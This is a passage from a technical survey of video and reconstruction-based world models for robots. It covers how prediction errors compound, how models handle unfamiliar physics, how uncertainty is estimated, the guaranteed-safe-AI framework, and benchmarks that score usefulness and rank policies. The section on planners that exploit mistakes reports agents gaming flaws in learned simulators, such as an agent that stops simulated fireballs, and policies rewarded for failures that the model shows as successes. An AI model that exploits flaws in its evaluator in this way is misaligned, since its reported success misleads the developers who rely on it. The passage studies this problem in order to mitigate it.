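Real errors may partly cancel, so their total could be smaller than the bound. With L = 1 and independent random errors of about 1 mm, the typical total after 20 steps would be √20 mm, or about 4.5 mm. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how errors grew in six video generators they had adapted to show an object hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Each model generated 12 seconds of video in two-second windows, and each window after the first started from the last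 two seconds of the model's own output. The average error grew almost in proportion to the number of windows, so the errors mostly added up instead of cancelling. Starting each window from true frames instead of the model's own removed 61% to 76% of the horizontal error, depending on the model.

Errors build up in this way because the model predicts each state from the previous one, not because it learned from many scenes. PhysTwin is fitted to a single toy, but it also computes each position from the last, so the same bound applies.

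A rollout can also start from the wrong state, which adds L^T e₀ to the total. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) gives an example from a 350-million-parameter model. When the tokeniser was shown a maze that was not in its training data, it put the agent and the goal in the right places but could draw the walls of a different maze. When it did, the dynamics network made its predictions for the wrong maze.

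### Training with noise and returning to real observations

World models usually train on recorded frames, but in use they predict from frames they generated themselves, so the ε that developers measure on recordings is too low. One remedy is to add noise to the past frames during training, so the model learns to predict the correct next frame from a slightly damaged history. Diffusion Forcing gives each frame its own noise level. Self Forcing instead trains the model on its own output.

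Training on noisy frames helps most with errors that look like image damage. The pendulum team redrew a model's generated swing as perfectly clean frames and let the model continue from those. The error hardly changed, so it came from the object's wrong motion, not from poor image quality. A sharp picture of a mug one centimetre from its true position looks like any other picture of a mug, so training on noisy frames can't teach the model to move it back.

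Replanning brings in real observations. If a robot looks at the table after every five steps, the worst-case error for L = 1.1 is 6 mm instead of 57 mm, provided the new observation is accurate. Restarting often from the model's own output doesn't have this effect. When Li and colleagues restarted their best model, Wan, more often in this way, its estimated damping rose to up to about twice the usual value, so the swings died out too quickly.

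A policy that trains in imagination gets no real observations during a rollout, so developers keep the rollouts short, as *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) does. *WoVR* (2026), which also trains robot policies inside a video model, starts rollouts from keyframes so that a policy can train on a late stage of a task without the model first generating all the earlier ones.

### Physics outside the training data

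A single step can also go badly wrong if the physics is unfamiliar. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied this with simple two-dimensional videos of balls that rolled, collided or fell. They trained models of 22 to 310 million parameters from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million videos. They then gave each model the first three frames of a new video and measured how fast the balls moved in the frames it generated.

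For a ball rolling at constant speed, the largest of these models had a velocity error of 0.012 when the ball's speed and size were within the training range. The measuring method alone had an error of 0.010, so the model's predictions were almost perfect. Outside the range, the error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce it. As the dataset grew a hundredfold, a medium-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.

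Kang and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating the most similar training examples. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a model sometimes made a slow ball reverse for no reason. Another model, trained only on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a square. This kind of change happened in all 1,400 tests.

The models did better when a test fell between familiar cases or combined familiar objects in a new way. In scenes with several falling and colliding objects, people judged 67% of the videos of new combinations physically implausible when the model had trained on 6 combinations. That fell to 10% when it had trained on 60. The number of training videos also rose from 600,000 to 6 million, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the greater variety.

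These results are from small models with no earlier training, and newer pendulum tests on large pretrained video generators gave different results. Li and colleagues adapted the generators using 5,206 clips of hanging lamps with effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres, then tested them outside this range, at 0.70 and 1.76 metres. A model that copied the nearest training example would be wrong by 14% to 17%, but the median error in the length implied by Wan's swings was at most 6.3%. Two models trained on the same clips without a pretrained generator had about half of Wan's error on ordinary validation clips, but they extrapolated in the right direction in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with 36 of 36 for Wan. Broad pretraining, which Kang's models lacked, therefore seems to help with extrapolation.

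The adapted models even learned a subtle effect. A real pendulum takes 7.1% longer per swing at 60 degrees than at 10, an effect that accounted for only 0.74% of the squared movement in the training clips. Five of the six models reproduced it when given two seconds of motion. From a single frame, only Wan did, in three runs out of four. Hunyuan left an object released at 60 degrees hanging motionless when it had only one frame, but predicted the swing correctly with two seconds of motion. A wrong estimate of the present state can therefore cause a bad prediction even if the model has learned the right law.

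Brief impacts were harder. In a test with a rocking block, the speed lost when the block hit the floor was 31% of the true loss. Pushing a mug also begins with a brief contact, so success with a smoothly swinging lamp may not carry over.

In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether video models follow physical values stated in a prompt. They gave ten models a starting image and text that specified gravity, friction and speed, for scenes such as a book sliding into a can. To estimate the gravity in a generated video, they replayed the scene in a physics simulator with different gravity values and chose the one that best matched the motion. On correct videos, this method was off by 3.6%. The gravity in the generated videos was almost unrelated to the gravity in the prompt, with rank correlations between −0.13 and +0.16. When the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62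 m/s², one model produced motion that best matched 11.8 m/s².

PhysResponse also tested pairs of conditions with opposite outcomes, such as a speed at which the book tips the can off the table and a slightly lower one at which it doesn't. The best model got both outcomes right in 42.1% of the pairs that could be judged, even though some prompts described what should happen. When the prompts didn't describe the outcome, no model exceeded 12.0%.

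The two studies are compatible because they supplied the physics in different ways. The length of a hanging lamp is visible, while PhysResponse stated its values in words. The pendulum models were also given the length as a number, but it had almost no effect on the motion they generated. Changing the number should have altered the object's natural period by 17%, but the period implied by Wan's motion changed by a median of 0.31%. An ordinary physics calculation, which does depend on the number, was off by 11.5 mm with the right length and by 175 to 214 mm with a wrong one. Wan, given the same wrong numbers, was off by 38 to 39 mm. A simulation built from a reconstruction is therefore more accurate than a video model if an engineer has measured the mug's friction, but it can be much less accurate if the engineer has guessed.

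Targeted training helps a model use stated values. After fine-tuning on simulated videos, one model's gravity error on new kinds of interaction fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%, depending on the version. The new interactions used familiar objects and familiar ranges of values, so this result doesn't show how the model would handle unfamiliar physics.

Hansen and Wang argue that most such errors come from sparse training data. Their training set covered 200 simulated tasks unevenly, with 26% of the frames from the 20 most represented tasks and 0.7% from the 20 least represented. Sampling the tasks equally made predictions more accurate and more responsive to actions. For ten new tasks, they added 50 recordings per task and used the model for planning. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.276 without the new recordings, 0.362 with recordings of an expert policy and 0.228 with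 recordings of random behaviour, so the choice of data matters as well as the amount.

### Planners that exploit mistakes

A planner looks for the actions with the best predicted result, but a prediction can be the best either because the actions are good or because the model overestimates them. Suppose that every push a robot considers would leave a mug 5 cm from its target, and that the model's estimates of this distance have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The best of 10 pushes will appear to leave the mug about 3.5 cm away, and the best of 1,000 about 1.8 cm. The real distance is 5 cm in both cases, so the longer search increases the prediction error without improving the result.

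In an extreme case described in *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing, and it could also make a fireball disappear as it began to form. This didn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber made such tricks less reliable by raising the model's "temperature", which makes its predictions more random. The scores below are the average number of time steps the agent survived.

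| Temperature | In the learned model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent playing at random survived for 210 steps, so the agent that scored best in the model did no better than random in the real game. Too much randomness in the model also hurt performance, because it made the model harder to learn from.

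Robot policies that train inside video models face the same problem. *WoVR* warns that a model may show a failed action as a success, and that reinforcement learning then rewards the policy for repeating the failure. The success bias described earlier makes this likely. Training also changes which states the policy reaches. According to Wu and colleagues, a learned simulator that is not updated fails most in the states that only the changed policy visits.

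Developers limit exploitation in several ways. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* keeps the policy close to its original behaviour, which the world model is more likely to predict well. WoVR updates the world model along with the policy, which *HaWMPO* (2026) describes as a response to reward signals distorted by changes in the policy. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) uses imagined outcomes only to choose which actions to try, then trains the policy to imitate real recordings of those actions.

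Planners and policies can exploit errors in reconstructions too. A planner that looks for the shortest route through a splat will favour a gap where the cameras missed a chair leg, because the route through it is shorter. A policy trained on rendered images can also learn to rely on their flaws. If the picture blurs whenever the simulated car leaves the recorded path, the policy can use the blur to detect that it is off course, but a real camera will give no such signal. The driver-assistance company comma.ai observed this kind of shortcut learning.

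### Measuring doubt in a fitted scene

For a fitted scene, the useful question is how far a surface could move before the renderings stopped matching the photographs. Goli, Reading and colleagues (2023) answer it for finished NeRFs in *Bayes' Rays*, without fitting the scene again. Their method imagines stretching the scene slightly at each point of a 3D grid and calculates how quickly the photometric loss would rise. In simplified form, if a shift of size δ raises the loss by ½hδ², the uncertainty in position is

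1/√(h + λ),

where λ is a small constant that limits the uncertainty when there is no evidence. Many cameras looking at a detailed surface give a large h. If 100 equally informative photographs replace one, h grows a hundredfold and the uncertainty falls to about a tenth. Behind the mug, where no camera looked, h is zero and the uncertainty is as large as λ allows. Users can display the result as a map and delete doubtful material, including many floaters.

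The method considers only small changes to the fitted shape and assumes the camera poses are correct. It could therefore assign low uncertainty to a shape that matches the photographs but is completely wrong, or to a surface displaced by a pose error. Its estimates also apply only to the scene as it was when photographed, so a chair that someone has since moved can still have very low uncertainty.

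### Measuring doubt in a learned model

One way to detect errors in learned models is to train several networks and compare their predictions. The predictions should agree where training data is plentiful, but they differ where it is thin, so disagreement signals a possible error. The robot system EmbodiedSkills, described in the section on planning, uses three networks in this way, but Wang and colleagues trained all three on the same data and gave them the same image and language encoders. If that data contains no missed grasps, all three may predict that the mug will rise even after a missed grasp. Training and running several large video models is also expensive.

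A method that takes less compute is to run one model several times with different starting noise. Hansen and Wang measured three signals: how much these samples differ, how much a predicted code changes when the model decodes it into a picture and encodes it again, and how much the prediction shifts during the last denoising steps. They divided each signal by the normal amount of motion in the task, because more motion raises all three. On 9,000 held-out clips, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value with the real prediction error. The clips came from familiar simulated tasks, so it is less certain how well the signals would work on a real robot in a new place.

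Differences between samples can also come from either the model's ignorance or real uncertainty about the world, and the differences alone don't show which. Even a perfect model's samples should differ on whether a push will move the opaque mug, and more training data would not change that. A model can also make the same mistake in every sample.

Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, trained a video model to report its confidence in each small part of the picture. An added network predicts the probability q that the error in that part of the latent will be below a chosen threshold. Training compares q with the outcome y, which is 1 if the error was below the threshold and 0 if not, using the Brier score (q − y)². If the true probability is p, the expected score is

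p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is smallest at q = p. The network therefore does best by reporting the true probability instead of exaggerating or hedging. In one video, the model invented a green object in the robot's gripper, and the confidence map marked that area as doubtful. This is more useful to a robot than a single score for the whole video, which is what an earlier method from *How Confident are Video Models* (2025) provides.

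Mei and colleagues found that the probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the parts given a confidence of 80% were accurate. But calibration doesn't guarantee that the confidence map shows where the errors are. If 90% of all parts are accurate, a network that gives every part a confidence of 90% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the other 10%. The correlation between confidence and error was fairly weak, at −0.37 for one version of the method and −0.17 for a more flexible one.

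The maps still highlighted many of the errors in 50 real recordings that the team made with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, objects or grippers. But the theoretical guarantee covers only situations like the training data, a limit that *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, notes for such methods in general. A planner that avoids uncertain predictions can therefore still choose a bad action if the model's confidence in the predicted outcome is wrongly high.

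### Safety proofs relative to a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter standard in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework combines a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier must then produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may also establish an upper limit on the probability of harm.

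In the mug example from the section on planning, the edge of the table is 30 cm away, and the planner chose a speed of 1.095 m/s because it assumed a coefficient of friction of 0.3. Suppose the world model instead allows any coefficient from 0.2 to 0.4. The mug slides furthest at 0.2, so it is certain to stay on the table only if

v² / (2 × 0.2 × 9.81) < 0.30,

which means a speed below about 1.08 m/s. The verifier would reject the planner's push.

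The proof applies to the real scene only if the world model is accurate. If someone has spilled coffee on the table, the friction may be below 0.2, and a push that the verifier approved could send the mug over the edge. Splat-Nav's collision checks have the same weakness, because they rigorously test for collisions with the blobs, which may not match the room. Real settings also contain people, cloth and liquids, which are much harder to describe in equations than a sliding mug.

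Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee holds only relative to its world model. They reply that the model only has to describe what matters for the specification, and that it can include its own uncertainty. It can be cautious instead of exact, as with the range of friction, as long as it covers what can really happen. They also rank world models by how much trust they deserve. A learned black-box simulator, such as a video model, ranks near the bottom. Models that experts can read and audit rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws rank higher still. AI systems could help write the more transparent models, which people would then check.

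These replies make the objection easier to deal with but don't remove it, because someone still has to measure the table or justify the lower limit of 0.2, and a proof cannot do that. Engineers can keep testing the model while the robot works. If the mug slides further than any friction in the range allows, the model is wrong and the program can stop the arm, though it may be too late to protect the mug.

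## Scoring images and scoring predicted outcomes

Researchers can easily score a reconstruction by comparing its renderings with real photographs. A model that predicts futures is harder to score because a video can look excellent while showing the wrong outcome. Since 2025, several teams have therefore built tests that measure how useful a model's predictions are to an agent.

### Comparing a rendering with a photograph

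The usual score for a rendering of a held-out photograph is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and MSE is the mean squared error over all pixels, then

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE) decibels.

An MSE of 0.001 gives 10 log₁₀(1,000) = 30 decibels and corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 3% of the brightness range. Halving the MSE adds about 3 decibels.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images, and equals 1 when they are identical. LPIPS passes both images through a neural network and measures how far apart the resulting features are, so a lower score means the images are more similar.

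These scores work because a static scene has only one correct image for each camera pose. The scores still depend on which photographs researchers hold out, as the tests away from the captured path showed.

### Several possible futures

In the earlier example, a push is equally likely to make a mug slide or tip over. If the recording shows it sliding, a model that samples both futures correctly will still show it tipping half the time, and each of those samples will get a lower PSNR. If a pixel's value has variance V across the possible futures, always predicting the average gives an expected squared error of V. A correct random sample gives 2V, because the sample and the real outcome vary independently. On those pixels, a perfect sampler therefore scores about 3 decibels lower than a blurred average of the two outcomes.

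PSNR can also be high when the outcome is wrong. Suppose a video is perfect except that the mug stays still when it should have slid. If the mug covers 1% of the picture, about 2% of the pixels are wrong, counting both where the mug is and where it should be. If the average squared error on those pixels is 0.05, the MSE is 0.001 and the PSNR is 30 decibels, which is higher than standard splatting's average in Jia and Appia's ordinary test.

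*A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (2023) reports that earlier video prediction models with almost identical image scores could differ widely in how well a robot performed when it used them to plan.

### FVD and what it ignores

The Fréchet video distance (FVD) is a common score for generated video. It compares a set of generated videos with a set of real ones, so no single video has to match a recording. A network turns each video into a list of features, and the program computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features for the real videos (r) and the generated ones (g). Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, give the formula as

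FVD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^{1/2}),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With only one feature, this reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. A low FVD therefore means that the generated videos have about the same average features and the same variety as the real ones.

FVD doesn't penalise a model for sampling a different future from the recorded one, but it doesn't measure whether each video matches its action either. If a model generated exact copies of the real videos and attached each one to the wrong action, its FVD would be zero.

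FVD is not very sensitive to motion either. Ge and colleagues warped every frame of each video in the same way, which gave an FVD of 317.10. Slightly milder warping that changed from frame to frame made the videos flicker badly, yet the FVD improved to 310.52. In a more closely matched comparison on six datasets, flicker raised FVD by 3.6% to 35.7%.

The usual features come from I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions, which can identify saxophone playing from the saxophone alone. When Ge and colleagues used features from VideoMAE-v2, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of videos, flicker from warping raised FVD about five times as much as it did with I3D. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) explains that appearance accounts for more of the distance than flicker does in I3D's features, and less in VideoMAE-v2's. Better features make FVD more sensitive to motion, but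 FVD still doesn't measure whether a video matches its action.

### WorldArena: looks and usefulness scored separately

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, tested 14 models on the simulated benchmark RoboTwin 2.0. They averaged 16 measures of video quality into one score. To measure usefulness, they trained a robot policy on each model's videos and, separately, had each model plan a robot's actions. They also used some models to test policies, which the next section covers.

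The video score had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with the success of policies trained on the videos, and 0.360 with success at planning. This suggests that the score matches human preferences much more closely than usefulness to a robot. However, the training and planning tests covered only six models and two tasks. With six models, even a correlation of 0.8 can arise by chance, so the correlations of 0.600 and 0.360 are weak evidence. The planning ranking also depended on the task, with TesserAct worst on one (1% success) and best on the other (35%).

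Some individual measures are more informative. Wan 2.6, a commercial video generator, scored 0.68 for image quality and 0.12 for the accuracy of the robot arm's path. Ctrl-World scored 0.35 and 0.48 on the same measures. Its path was more accurate partly because it receives the robot's actions, while Wan 2.6 receives only text and has to infer the path.

For another measure, called "action following", Shang and colleagues give a model one starting image and three different instructions, then measure how much the three videos differ. This can be misleading, because videos can differ without following their instructions. The text-controlled version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5 scored highest on this measure, although it was second worst of the 14 at following instructions.

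### World-in-World: success in closed loop

In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) put each model inside an agent and measured how often the agent completed its task. At each step, a policy proposed several plans, the model generated a video for each, and the agent carried out the plan whose video scored best, then replanned. Hou and colleagues consider this kind of test harder than scoring videos alone, because prediction errors can build up.

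The table shows results with a large vision-language model as the policy. The extra training used recordings of actions and observations from the same simulators as the tests, but from different homes for the first three tasks.

| Task | No world model | Best video generator as released | Best after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% | 62.6% |
| Find the place where a photo was taken | 35.4% | 43.1% | 46.5% |
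| Answer questions about a home (score out of 100) | 45.7 | 47.2 | 48.6 |
| Move objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 44.5% | 46.5% |

In the first three tasks, the agent's actions only move its camera. In the robot arm task, the arm has to move objects. The best model raised success there by two percentage points, which is about four more successes in 200 episodes and could be chance. With a weaker policy, a world model raised success from 24.0% to 44.7%, but the vision-language model did as well without a world model. Zhang and colleagues think that contact between objects is much harder to predict than a change of view.

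For the recognition task, Zhang and colleagues also compared success with the videos' visual quality and "controllability". Videos that scored higher on visual quality, according to two networks trained on human preferences, did not reliably lead to more success. Controllability was a better guide. It is defined as 1 − LPIPS, computed between the predicted view and the true view after the same action, so it is also an image score. In a static home, the camera movement determines the right image, so controllability works here for the same reason that PSNR works for a splat.

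The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites these results to question whether a better FVD means a better simulator. The doubt is reasonable, but Zhang and colleagues compared success with a visual score other than FVD.

### RoboPhys-3D: checking a generated video by reconstructing it

In *RoboPhys-3D*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use 3D reconstruction to check generated videos. They recorded 100 simulated episodes of each of 50 RoboTwin tasks and fine-tuned four video models on part of the data. Each model generated the rest of an episode from a starting image and a text description. The team processed the generated and recorded videos with the same reconstruction methods, including VGGT-Ω and a dynamic form of Gaussian splatting, and compared the positions and paths of the robot and objects. They also used another network to infer the robot's actions from each generated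 video, and ran those actions in the simulator.

The table gives each model's score as a percentage of the true videos' score, averaged over the original and reconstructed versions.

| | Cosmos 3 | Wan 2.2 | CogVideoX 1.5 | RoboDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D consistency | 102 | 99 | 106 | 100 |
| Realistic contact, judged by a vision-language model | 109 | 109 | 88 | 85 |
| Objects in the right places | 61 | 33 | 12 | 19 |
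| Accuracy of paths | 73 | 63 | 60 | 37 |
| Task success | 86 | 64 | 16 | 6 |

CogVideoX had the best 3D consistency, but its videos seldom led to success. Reconstructing a video can reveal that a mug changes shape or that the room doesn't fit together, but it can't by itself reveal a wrong outcome, because a mug that slides twice as far as it should is still a consistent 3D object. A video in which hardly anything moves is especially easy to reconstruct. The team found the wrong positions only by comparing the videos with the true episodes. The vision-language model also missed these errors, and rated contact in two models' videos as more realistic than in the true ones.

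Reconstruction also adds errors. On a combined score from 0 to 1, the true videos scored 0.836 before processing, 0.759 after VGGT-Ω, and 0.466 after dynamic splatting. Cosmos 3's videos scored 0.553 after dynamic splatting, higher than the true videos. The paper's appendix describes generated videos that start from reconstructed frames, and a generator can repair some of the damage in those frames, which may explain the higher score. Wang and colleagues compare generated and true videos after the same processing to separate generation errors from reconstruction errors, but the comparison is unreliable when reconstruction damages the true videos this badly.

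The combined score averages eight measures that the team chose because they correlated with task success, which partly explains its high correlation with success (0.955 for the replayed actions). Individually, FVD had a correlation above 0.7 with all three of the team's measures of success, while PSNR and SSIM passed a threshold of 0.5 but not 0.6. Of four networks that predict how attractive people find an image, only one passed 0.5. As in World-in-World, similarity to what really happened predicted success better than attractiveness did. But the four models being scored differ greatly in ability, so FVD may separate the best from the worst here yet be unable to rank two good ones.

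Like Cosmos 3's training captions, the text descriptions contain part of the answer. A vision-language model wrote them after watching the true video, and they include the robot's movements and the object's final position. Wan scored 0.578 with these descriptions and 0.496 with only the task instruction.

### Testing different actions from the same start

A planner has no recording of the future, so it has to choose an action using only the predictions. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether image scores help with this choice. They ran 16 candidate actions from the same state of a simulated household scene, resetting it each time, and recorded which ones led to success. Over 48 starting states, choosing at random would succeed 68.9% of the time, and always choosing the best candidate would succeed 79.2% of the time. Choosing the video whose last frame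 was most similar to the current image, measured by SSIM, succeeded 68.8% of the time. Choosing by a vision-language model's judgment of progress gave 66.7%, as did choosing by the model's own estimate of success.

In 42 of the 48 states, however, all 16 candidates succeeded or all 16 failed, so only the other six states were useful for comparing the scores. Picking candidates that were further apart did not produce more states with mixed outcomes. In a second experiment, 13 of 64 states had mixed outcomes. Choosing candidates by the best score gave a success rate of 51.6%, compared with 50.2% for choosing at random and 59.4% for always choosing the best candidate. A good test needs actions that lead to different outcomes, and researchers have to run the actions to find out whether they do.

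*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead alters successful robot actions so that they should fail, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. It tests 12 model configurations with the original and altered actions from the same starting image. Additional training on recordings from one type of robot raised the rate at which DreamDojo's 2-billion-parameter model showed normal tasks being completed from 14% to 92%, but lowered its score for showing failures as failures from 48.7 to 23.1. A test with only successful actions would have missed this decline.

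Testing only failures would also be misleading, because a model that always predicted failure would get a perfect score. Wan 2.1 had the highest failure score, 87.2, but completed only 58% of the normal tasks, so it may sometimes have shown a failure for the wrong reason. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the term "counterfactual collapse" for plausible predictions that don't distinguish between actions with different consequences.

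Altered actions don't always fail. *World Models Dream of Success* describes running actions altered in the same ways, at several strengths, in a simulator. In one set of tasks, 1,196 of 1,680 still succeeded. The released version of Cosmos Policy gave a randomly chosen success a higher value than a randomly chosen failure 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing. On another set of tasks, it rated only 2.5% of the failures as successes, but it rated almost every attempt as a failure, including 99.7% of the successes.

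To test predictions about the mug, researchers could return it to the same spot, push it at many speeds, including some that send it off the table, and measure where it stops. They would score a model on how accurately it predicted the distance and whether it predicted the fall. If the same push can end in different ways, they could repeat it and compare how often each outcome occurs with how often it appears in the model's samples. The same test works for a physics simulation of a reconstructed table, because the score doesn't depend on whether the prediction is a video or a number.

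## Testing the same policies in reconstructed and generated worlds

Developers often have several versions of a robot policy and want to know which works best. Trying each version on a real robot is slow, because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt and stop the arm if it is about to break something. If the policies that do well in a simulated world also do well in reality, developers can do most of this testing on a computer. To check this, researchers run the same policies in the simulated world and on a real robot and compare the success rates.

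### Two measures of agreement

Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and Sᵢ its success rate in simulation. Pearson's correlation coefficient r measures how closely the pairs (Rᵢ, Sᵢ) follow a straight line:

r = Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √(Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σᵢ (Sᵢ − S̄)²),

where R̄ and S̄ are the averages over all the policies. It equals 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and is near 0 if the rates are unrelated.

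The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how much the ranking mistakes matter. For each policy, we look at the other policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in real success rate. MMRV is the average of these differences over all N policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| vᵢⱼ,

where vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator orders policies i and j wrongly and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking gives 0.

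| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate | Worst ranking mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 (against B) |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 (against A) |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

In this example, r is 0.78 and MMRV is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0)/3 = 0.2. Despite the fairly high correlation, a developer who trusted the simulator would choose policy B, which succeeds 50% of the time, over policy A, which succeeds 80% of the time.

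An error that scales every policy's success rate by the same factor does not affect r or MMRV. If the simulator halved every real rate, giving 0.4, 0.25 and 0.1, r would be 1 and MMRV would be 0. The developer would choose the right policy but expect it to fail more often than it succeeds.

The value of r also depends on how much the policies differ. Suppose the real rates have a standard deviation of s, and the simulator adds independent errors with a standard deviation of e. Then r is about s/√(s² + e²). If e is 5 percentage points, r is about 0.98 when s is 25 points and 0.71 when s is 5 points. The same simulator can therefore have a high r on a mixture of strong and weak policies and a much lower r on similar versions of one policy.

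As with WorldArena's six models, a small sample can also give a high r by chance. If four policies' two sets of scores are unrelated and normally distributed, r will still be 0.9 or higher one time in twenty.

### PolaRiS: scanned rooms and a physics engine

In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of real workspaces to test general-purpose VLAs. A user films the scene for two to five minutes with a printed board in view, whose known size sets the scale. The software fits a splat made of flat discs, which follow surfaces more closely than thick blobs, and combines depth images rendered from the splat into a mesh. As in the simulations described earlier, the mesh determines the contacts and the splat provides the images. The physics engine here is Isaac Sim.

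The movable objects come from TRELLIS, a generative model that turns a few photographs of an object into a complete 3D shape, including the sides the photographs don't show. PolaRiS therefore fits the room to images of that room, but gets the objects the robot picks up from a model trained on many objects. Users can estimate each object's mass, and the contact settings are the engine's defaults. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total.

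The team built six pairs of real and simulated scenes at two universities, each with a different task, such as putting a coffee cup on a cutting board or stacking blocks on a tray. Each policy made 20 attempts per task in reality and 50 in simulation, and received partial credit for steps such as reaching and lifting the object. The average r across scenes was 0.9, and the lowest was 0.81. The result for each scene matters because a developer may want to know which policy will work in one particular kitchen. However, each correlation is based on only a handful of policies, and because the same policies appear in all six scenes, the correlations are not independent evidence.

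These tests produced high correlations even though nobody measured the coffee cup's friction. This suggests that ranking policies on simple tasks with rigid objects requires less accurate physics than predicting how far a cup will slide. For example, a policy that reaches for the wrong object will fail whatever the friction is.

PolaRiS scores also correlated at 0.98 with the policies' scores on RoboArena, the public ranking based on real robots. Jain and colleagues caution that RoboArena includes soft objects and complicated contacts that their scenes don't cover, and they don't consider PolaRiS a full replacement for real tests.

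### Preparing the policies for simulated images

PolaRiS ranked the policies well only after they had some training on simulated images. Without this training, the policies could do some of the tasks, but the correlation was too low to rank them accurately. The team therefore collected about 350 demonstrations in 15 other simulated scenes, with different objects and tasks, and trained each policy for 1,000 steps on a mixture of 10% simulated and 90% real data. Demonstrations from the test scenes worked about equally well, so a user can add a new scene without collecting demonstrations in it. Training for too long made the correlation worse. The method also requires access to the policy's weights.

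Jain and colleagues think the policies need this preparation because of small visual differences, such as missing shadows between objects. They tested the idea by connecting a real robot to the simulation in two ways. First, a policy saw real images while the real arm moved to the positions that the simulated arm had reached, and performance didn't fall. Then the policy saw simulated images while the simulated arm copied the real arm's movements, and performance fell by about 25% across three tasks. These results fit their explanation, but the arm handled real objects in the first test and simulated ones in the second, so inaccurately simulated contact could account for part of the drop.

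### Ctrl-World in the same comparison

PolaRiS also ran the policies in Ctrl-World, the action-conditioned video model compared with DreamTrue earlier. People scored the generated videos, which was difficult because objects often changed or appeared without cause during contact with the robot. The resulting scores ranked the policies in the wrong order, with an MMRV of 0.22.

This is one of the few direct comparisons between a reconstructed and a generated world, but it is limited evidence about generated worlds in general. It covers only one openly available generative model, Ctrl-World, and the developers of the competing method, PolaRiS, ran the test. They also prepared the policies for PolaRiS's images but describe no similar step for Ctrl-World. Their finding about Ctrl-World itself is better supported, because DreamTrue's developers also found that Ctrl-World showed some failed attempts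 as successes.

The same study shows that a physics engine alone is not enough to predict real performance. On the hand-built simulated benchmark LIBERO, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although their real performance ranged from poor to good. The team had trained the policies for up to 50,000 steps for LIBERO, compared with 1,000 for PolaRiS. Scanning the real scene seems to help because it tests the policies in the situations where their performance differs.

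### Colour and stiffness in the soft-body simulation

Zhang and colleagues, whose simulation of a plush sloth, a rope and a T-shaped block appeared earlier, tested how much the appearance and the physics each contribute. They trained four types of policy using only real demonstrations of the task, and saved each policy at several points during training. Each saved policy made 16 to 27 attempts per task in both worlds.

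The team then removed or degraded one part of the simulation at a time. In one version, they skipped the colour correction that makes a splat built from phone footage match the robot's cameras. In another, they made the physics less accurate by giving all the springs in the toy or rope the same stiffness, or by changing the friction of the block. For comparison, they built the rope and block tasks in IsaacLab. The table gives r, with MMRV in brackets.

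| | Packing the toy | Threading the rope | Pushing the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | 0.944 (0.076) | 0.901 (0.174) | 0.915 (0.108) |
| No colour correction | 0.805 (0.200) | 0.714 (0.343) | 0.529 (0.354) |
| Less accurate physics | 0.694 (0.241) | 0.832 (0.248) | 0.905 (0.100) |
| IsaacLab | not possible | 0.237 (0.270) | 0.649 (0.196) |

For the toy, less accurate physics mattered more than uncorrected colours, because the limbs no longer fitted into the box properly. For the block, changing the friction hardly mattered, but leaving the colours uncorrected reduced r from 0.915 to 0.529. A policy chooses its actions from images, so a wrong colour can change where it pushes the block, and the physics engine then correctly computes the result of the wrong push. A simulation for testing policies therefore needs a good observation model as well as a good transition model.

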